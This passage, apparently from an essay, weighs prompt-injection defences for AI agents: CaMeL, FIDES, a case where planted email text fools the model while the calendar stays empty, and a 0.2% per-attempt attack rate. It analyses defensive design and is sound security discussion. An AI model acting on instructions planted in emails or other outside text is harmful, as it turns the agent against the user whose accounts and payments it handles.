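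Others make stronger claims for their defences. Debenedetti and colleagues titled their paper on CaMeL *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Microsoft's FIDES, a related system, also tracks where information came from. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES as preventing indirect injection deterministically, meaning by fixed rules rather than a model's judgement.

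These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different parts of the system. David C's argument is about the model, and all of it is compatible with CaMeL's design, which assumes that planted text will fool the reading model and is meant only to prevent certain actions from following. In Maya's case, the text fools the reading model, as he would predict, but the calendar stays empty. The design even resembles the parameterised queries that fixed SQL injection, with the plan as the command and the emails as the values.

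The comparison fails because a database never has to execute the values it stores, while a useful agent sometimes has to act on what an email says. Security by design is a reasonable description for tasks where the agent can fix its plan in advance, provided that the interpreter, the labels and the policy are sound. For other tasks, a developer has to let some outside text influence what the agent does, and David C's warning applies to that text. The disagreement is over how much of what people want from agents can be planned in advance. The benchmarks don't settle it, because nobody knows how closely their tasks match the ones people will delegate.

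The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 uses "solved" in a looser sense, to describe a model that attackers rarely fool in tests. That may be enough for someone who wants a summary of the news, but it is less reassuring if the agent can make payments, because an attacker can choose when to try and the rate of 0.2% per attempt is an average over attacks people already knew about.
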